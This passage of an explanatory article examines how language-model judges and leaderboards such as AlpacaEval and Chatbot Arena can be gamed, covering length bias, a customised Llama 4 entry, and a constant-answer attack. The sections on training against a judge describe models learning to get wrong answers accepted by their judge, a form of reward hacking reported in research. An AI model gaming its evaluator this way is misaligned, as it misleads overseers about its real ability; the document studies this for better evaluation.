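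That comparison is unfair because the regression is not meant to predict votes on answers of unequal length. Its estimates should be compared with the human votes on matched pairs, where the average difference falls to 8.3 points, or 4.6 without the concise answers. Even this test is only approximate, because the regression estimates the result at the baseline's usual length, while AdapAlpaca changes the length of the reference. But for Qwen's concise answers the regression gives 31.0 per cent and the raters 8.6, and this difference in method seems unlikely to explain so large a gap.

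The matched results are also puzzling in two ways. AdapAlpaca's shortest references usually lost to the ordinary ones, so they should have been easier to beat, but the judge's verdicts show the concise answers from Llama and Qwen doing worse against them than against the ordinary references. The judge and raters also agree surprisingly closely. If they disagreed on a fifth of the instructions, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 1.3 points, but none of the nine gaps exceeds 1.2. An independent replication would help.

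Matching lets people vote on the same pairs the judge saw, which isn't possible with a length-controlled rate because the equal-length answers behind it are hypothetical. But matching requires new references and new verdicts, and the length bands are wide enough that a 20-word answer can be compared with a 190-word one.

Matching also hides a model's poor choice of length. In one of the paper's examples, the instruction was to decide whether a tweet was offensive. GPT-4 preferred a long, redundant answer to AlpacaEval's shorter reference, while people preferred the reference. When the reference was about as long as the redundant answer, GPT-4 and the human voters agreed, but the comparison no longer included the concise answer that people had preferred.

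The regression is the practical choice for a leaderboard with thousands of stored verdicts. Matching is better for comparing a few models whose answers are much longer or shorter than the baseline's. The paper used matching to check how much of the gain from direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on preferred and rejected answers, came from longer answers. For the 70-billion-parameter version of the open model TÜLU 2, the gain was 8.3 points against the ordinary references and 7.0 against matched ones, so most of the gain remained.

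### The reliability of Chatbot Arena

A dispute in April 2025 showed that developers could also tailor a model to human voters. LMArena, as the site was then called, published more than 2,000 battles involving Meta's Llama 4 Maverick after users questioned its high ranking. LMArena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). In its announcement, Meta had attributed the entry's score of 1417 to an "experimental chat version" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

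The Decoder (2025) reported that answers in the published battles were consistently longer and more heavily formatted. When LMArena tested the publicly downloadable version, it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised entries and that Meta had labelled this one experimental.

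The same month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) criticized the ranking more broadly in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using data from two million battles and 243 models. They found that a few companies could test many variants privately and publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Every measured score contains some luck, so the best of 27 equally good variants will usually look better than it is.

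Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, which can help a developer train for the leaderboard. In their experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0 to 70 per cent raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. They also found that the site had retired 205 models without announcing it, which can make a Bradley–Terry ranking less reliable. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which submits models to the leaderboard, and they disclose that this experience prompted the study.

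Arena replied that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test multiple variants if the site had capacity. It estimated that private testing gives an advantage of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and argued that this advantage disappears as new votes arrive. It also objected that the training experiment did not measure human votes, because ArenaHard uses a language model as its judge. This objection is sound, but the result should still concern anyone who relies on language-model judges.

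Eleven points correspond to a win rate of only 51.6 per cent, but they can change the order of closely ranked models. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduces the site's open-source ranking software, includes an example ranking based on data released in July 2025. In that ranking, 11 extra points would move the eighth-placed model to fourth. Arena also argued that any substantial boost must come from real improvements to the model. The Maverick case is a reason to doubt this, because a developer can make a model more appealing to voters without making its answers more accurate.

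Arena has since adopted some of the reforms. In *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, its policy as of April 2026, Arena promises to publish a list of retired models and to mark a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. If a model is listed early and the released version differs, Arena removes the model until it can test the released version. Developers may still test several variants and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had called for Arena to publish every result and set a fixed limit on variants, such as three at a time.

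Arena still ranks models using Bradley–Terry scores and style control. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, the regression has given less weight to common types of battle since July 2025, so that heavily sampled models do not dominate. The search leaderboard has defaulted to scores without style control since August 2025, because style affects votes differently there. In May 2026, Arena added corrections for two biases in votes collected during ordinary chats, including a bias towards the answer on the left.

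Arena now also publishes a rank spread, the range of ranks that the confidence intervals allow. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals extend above the bottom of its own. In the July 2025 example, OpenAI's o3 was fourth by score, but its rank among the ten models listed could be from second to ninth. If the 2024 Arena ranking was similarly uncertain, some of the 2.2-place difference that remained after length control may have come from that uncertainty rather than from AlpacaEval's judge.

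## What happens when models are optimised against the judge

According to Goodhart's law, a measure becomes unreliable once people target it. For example, answer length stops predicting quality once developers pad answers to win comparisons.

The reshuffle of March 2024, which raised Claude 3 Opus and lowered Snorkel's wordier Mistral model, looks like a case of this. Snorkel had tuned its model with direct preference optimisation, generated 16 answers to each instruction, and submitted the one ranked highest by PairRM, a small model that ranks answers. Two other entries with PairRM in their names also had long answers, averaging 2,521 and 2,195 characters, and each fell eight places.

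The pattern fits the hypothesis of Dubois and colleagues that developers had exploited the judge's bias, but it can't show why a model is wordy. PairRM is not AlpacaEval's judge, and a model tuned to please any reader who likes long answers would grow wordier even if its developers had never looked at the leaderboard. Picking the best of 16 answers can also improve the score without making answers much longer. For another entry, Samba-CoE-v0.2, the selection added only 109 characters to the average answer, and the length-controlled score was 3.9 points higher than without it. Stronger evidence of exploitation would be successive versions of one model whose answers grew longer, but no better to human readers, after its developers began tracking AlpacaEval.

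### The corrected score as a target

The length-controlled score then became the number to raise. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, introduced a variant of direct preference optimisation that rewards an answer according to its average log-probability per token:

reward = (β / number of tokens) × log-probability of the answer

where β is a scaling constant. Training widens the gap between the rewards of the preferred and rejected answers. The total log-probability falls as an answer gets longer, so without the division, training has to inflate the probability of long answers whenever the preferred one is longer. Meng and colleagues found that removing the division led to longer and worse answers.

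Their best model started from Gemma-2-9B-it, an open Google model with nine billion parameters. Training raised its length-controlled win rate from 51.1 to 72.4 per cent and its raw rate from 38.1 to 65.9. Its answers grew from 1,571 to 1,833 characters but stayed shorter than GPT-4 Turbo's baseline answers, at 2,049, so it did not win by writing more than the baseline. In Klu's copy of the July 2024 leaderboard, the top model, GPT-4 Omni, had a length-controlled win rate of 57.5 per cent.

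Human voters also rated the tuned model above the original. In September 2024 it ranked 25th on Chatbot Arena, compared with 36th for the original, and first among models with fewer than ten billion parameters. The training had made an improvement that people noticed, but AlpacaEval greatly overstated the model's rank among its competitors.

The gain also did not extend to questions with known answers. Princeton NLP's *gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO Model Card* reports that accuracy went from 87.4 to 88.0 per cent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and from 72.7 to 72.2 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. The 21-point rise on AlpacaEval may still reflect real improvement, since answers can become clearer or better organised even if the model's knowledge has not improved, but it is not evidence of better knowledge or reasoning.

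By December 2024 many developers had taken the same approach. Klu lists the five best community entries that were not deliberate attacks, with length-controlled scores from 75.1 to 78.5 per cent, and three of them have Gemma-2-9B-it in their names. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) went further in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* by giving every question the same unrelated answer. Length control raised this answer's score from 76.9 to 86.5 per cent because it was short.

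Papers on preference training still reported the score in 2026, under an official protocol whose default judge is GPT-4 Turbo. One reason is that using the same judge lets them compare new results with published ones. *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (Oi, Ukai and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with three older ones on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the results for those three match the SimPO paper's to the decimal. With a newer judge, all the methods would have had to be run again. Klu notes that AlpacaEval added GPT-4.1 as an optional judge in August 2025, but its scores are not comparable with the published leaderboard.

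Researchers can optimise for the score without training on the judge's verdicts by choosing the settings that score best. Oi and colleagues split each answer into parts and apply the training objective to each part. With 128 parts, their method achieved its headline result of 45.8 per cent, against 44.7 for SimPO. With 256 parts, the main setting in their mathematics experiments, it scored 44.6.

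*SP2DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports choosing training settings by their length-controlled score. Its method trains harder on pairs of answers that differ in substance than on pairs that differ only in style. The paper kept the best of three settings for ordinary direct preference optimisation and the best of at least nine for its own method. The new method scored higher on two of four models, by 1.07 and 0.10 points, and lower on the other two, by 0.61 and 1.34. The two wins are weak evidence for the method because trying more settings gave it more chances to score well by luck.

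The noise is large compared with such margins. In AlpacaEval's first version, a model with a win rate of 41.2 per cent had a standard error of 1.7 points. Separate runs of the same model can differ by more than that. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with no further training, has a length-controlled score of 22.9 in Klu's copy of the leaderboard and 26.0 in the SimPO paper, perhaps because the answers were generated with different settings.

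The correction is still much better than no correction. Before He et al. trained Gemma-3-4B-IT, a model with four billion parameters, it had a raw win rate of 55.0 per cent against GPT-4 Turbo but a length-controlled rate of only 39.0 per cent.

### Training a model on a judge's approval

Nobody knows how much of a gain on a leaderboard is real. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, studied optimisation against a judge on GSM8K, where every answer is either right or wrong. Wang trained two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, using a judge's approval as the only reward. The judge saw the problem and the proposed solution, but not the correct answer, and had to say whether the final answer was right. The reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured "Yes" over "No".

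At each training step, the model wrote eight solutions to each of eight problems, and the algorithm made solutions with above-average rewards more likely. The judges did not change during training. Wang tested the models on 200 problems not used in training. Before training, the 0.5B model solved 33 per cent of them and the 1.5B model 61 per cent. The table gives the share of test answers that the judge accepted before training and after 150 steps, and the share that were correct after 150 steps.

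| Judge | 0.5B model, accepted | 0.5B model, correct | 1.5B model, accepted | 1.5B model, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.78 → 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.57 → 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.69 → 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.66 → 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.60 → 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.65 → 0.93 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.60 → 0.88 | 0.30 | – | – |
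| OLMo-2-1B | 0.62 → 1.00 | 0.02 | – | – |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.59 → 0.94 | 0.21 | – | – |
| Qwen3-0.6B | – | – | not recorded | 0.47 |

Under the Qwen2.5-3B judge, the 0.5B model's acceptance rate rose from 0.57 to 0.91 while its accuracy fell from 0.33 to 0.25, a loss of about 16 problems out of 200. With the weakest judges, the model ended up solving almost no problems, and the judges accepted nearly everything it wrote.

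Some of the accepted errors were ordinary. In one problem, three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The 1.5B model worked out all three numbers correctly but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the 7B judge still accepted the answer. A length correction would not catch this. When Wang compared lengths for the Qwen3-0.6B judge, the wrong answers it accepted averaged 186 tokens and the other answers 183.

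A developer watching only the training data could easily have missed the problem, because accuracy on the training problems rose at first in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and judge. During training the model samples its answers with some randomness, whereas in the main test it always gives its most likely answer. Wang checked four combinations after 50 steps and found that most of the rise occurred because random sampling more often produced the answers that were already most likely. For the 0.5B model under the 3B judge, accuracy on the test problems rose by 13 percentage points with random sampling and by 0.4 points without it.

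To check whether so short a training run could improve the models under any reward, Wang repeated it with a reward for correct answers and tested the models on 500 problems. The 1.5B model improved by 5.4 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.3 to 9.6. The 0.5B model improved by 2.2 points, but its interval included zero. The judge's reward therefore explains why the 1.5B model failed to improve, but the 0.5B model might not have improved anyway. The short run does not explain the large declines, because on the original 200 problems the 0.5B model still solved 32 per cent after training with the correctness reward, compared with 9 per cent after training with the Qwen2.5-1.5B judge.

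Better judges were fooled less deeply. Wang set each judge's threshold before training so that it accepted 80 per cent of correct answers, and then measured how many wrong answers got through:

fooled fraction = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀)

where F₀ is the share of wrong answers accepted at the start and F the share accepted late in training. For the 0.5B model, F rose from 0.27 to 0.86 under the Qwen2.5-3B judge, a fooled fraction of 0.82. Under the 7B judge it rose from 0.16 to 0.47, a fooled fraction of 0.37.

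Judges with more initial skill tended to be fooled less. Across the 12 combinations, the fooled fraction had a Spearman correlation of −0.69 with initial skill, which Wang measured as the chance that the judge scored a random correct answer above a random wrong one. The interval is wide (−0.94 to −0.14), and Wang warns that it is, if anything, too narrow, because the combinations share judges and models. Within each family the larger judge was fooled less, but size alone was a poor predictor across families. The fooled fraction was 0.85 for OLMo-2-7B, more than twice that of the Qwen judge of the same size.

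Wang's results don't fit well with some researchers' expectation that a judge will fail when the model it grades catches up with it in ability. The 3B judge was further ahead of the 0.5B model than the 7B judge was of the 1.5B model, yet it was fooled by half of the available wrong answers about 3.5 times sooner in training. Twelve combinations of judge and model are too few to separate the effect of the judge's own skill from that of its lead over the model, and nearly all the judges were at least as large as the models they graded.

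Which of a judge's flaws a model exploits first may also be predictable. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) found that it was the flaw with the highest product of how often the model produces outputs that exploit it and how often the judge accepts those outputs.

These experiments trained small models directly on the judge's output, so the models were optimised against their judge more strongly than most AlpacaEval entries are against GPT-4 Turbo. The results are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how inflated any particular leaderboard score is.

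### Correcting more than length, and correcting earlier

None of this refutes Dubois and colleagues, who set out to remove the effect of length and say they do not aim to solve the other problems of language-model judges. Adding a term to their regression for another bias, such as one towards markdown, requires someone to identify and measure the relevant feature first. It is harder to measure how plausible a wrong sum looks than to count headings.

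Another option is to correct the reward before training, so that the model has less reason to become wordy in the first place. In Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, the rewards come from a reward model, which gives each answer a numerical score. The method estimates the average reward at each answer length and subtracts the difference between those averages from the difference in reward:

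corrected margin = (r₁ − r₂) − (average reward at length 1 − average reward at length 2)

In an invented example, a long answer scores 3.5 and a short one 2.8, while answers of those lengths average 3.0 and 2.0. Subtracting the averages turns the long answer's lead of 0.7 into a deficit of 0.3, so training now treats the short answer as the better one. The averages come from a regression that gives most weight to answers of similar length. The regression takes 30 seconds on one processor for 300,000 answers.

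Huang and colleagues tested this with two models and two reward models, FsfairX and GRM. For each of about 60,000 instructions, they used the rewards to choose the best and worst of five answers, and then applied direct preference optimisation. They report the length-controlled win rate and the average score on eight standard benchmarks, including GSM8K and MMLU.

| Model and reward model | LC, untrained | LC, original reward | LC, corrected reward | Benchmarks, untrained | Benchmarks, original reward | Benchmarks, corrected reward |
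|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, FsfairX | 23.9 | 41.8 | 51.4 | 62.7 | 60.5 | 61.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, GRM | 23.9 | 41.0 | 50.5 | 62.7 | 60.9 | 61.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B, FsfairX | 47.0 | 62.8 | 69.5 | 63.7 | 58.9 | 60.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B, GRM | 47.0 | 63.2 | 70.5 | 63.7 | 55.3 | 58.3 |

The correction raised the length-controlled win rate by 7 to 10 points and recovered part of the benchmark performance lost in training. For Llama with FsfairX, it also shortened the average answer from 2,404 characters to 1,867. A cruder method, which subtracts a fixed penalty for every character, achieved most of the same gain. For Llama with GRM, the cruder method gave a slightly better benchmark average, 62.1.

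The benchmark columns matter more here, because using a length-controlled score to evaluate a length-corrected reward is partly circular. In all four cases the benchmark average stayed below the untrained model's. Even with the corrected reward, Gemma with GRM lost 5.4 points on the benchmarks while gaining 23.5 on AlpacaEval, so the length-controlled score did not reflect the loss. Huang and colleagues suggest that a higher learning rate may explain why Gemma lost more than Llama.

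### Checks for a tuned model

A developer can avoid some of these problems by choosing settings on one set of instructions and reporting the score on another. A second judge also helps if it comes from a different model family and had no part in training or selection. Dubois and colleagues repeated their comparison of five models with Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large as judges, and the order stayed the same but the scores changed. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 got 30.2 per cent from GPT-4 Turbo, 20.5 from Claude and 34.3 from Mistral. Because scores vary this much between judges, developers should compare the tuned model's gain over the untuned model under each judge. The five models were general-purpose products, so their stable order does not guarantee that a gain from tuning will carry over to another judge.

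Problems with known solutions can test both the model and the judge. Testing the model on them before and after tuning would reveal a loss like Gemma's. Wang's measure of a judge's initial skill requires only a batch of correct and incorrect answers.

Evaluating a tuned model on open-ended questions requires fresh human votes. AlpacaEval's maintainers advise users to validate the judge on their own instructions and human annotations, and not to rely on the benchmark for decisions such as model release. Voters should compare the tuned and untuned versions on new instructions without knowing which is which. About 400 votes, each on a different instruction, estimate a win rate to within five points either way, enough to confirm a large gain but not a one-point difference between training methods.

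Finally, reports of a length-controlled score should also give the raw win rate and average answer length. Princeton NLP reported figures for two versions of Gemma-2-9B-it, one tuned with ordinary direct preference optimisation (DPO) and the other with SimPO. Their raw win rates were almost equal, at 65.4 per cent for DPO and 65.9 for SimPO, but their length-controlled rates were 67.8 and 72.4. SimPO's answers averaged 1,833 characters and DPO's 2,016, so most of SimPO's lead comes from the adjustment for length. How seriously to take that lead depends on how far one trusts the regression behind the adjustment.
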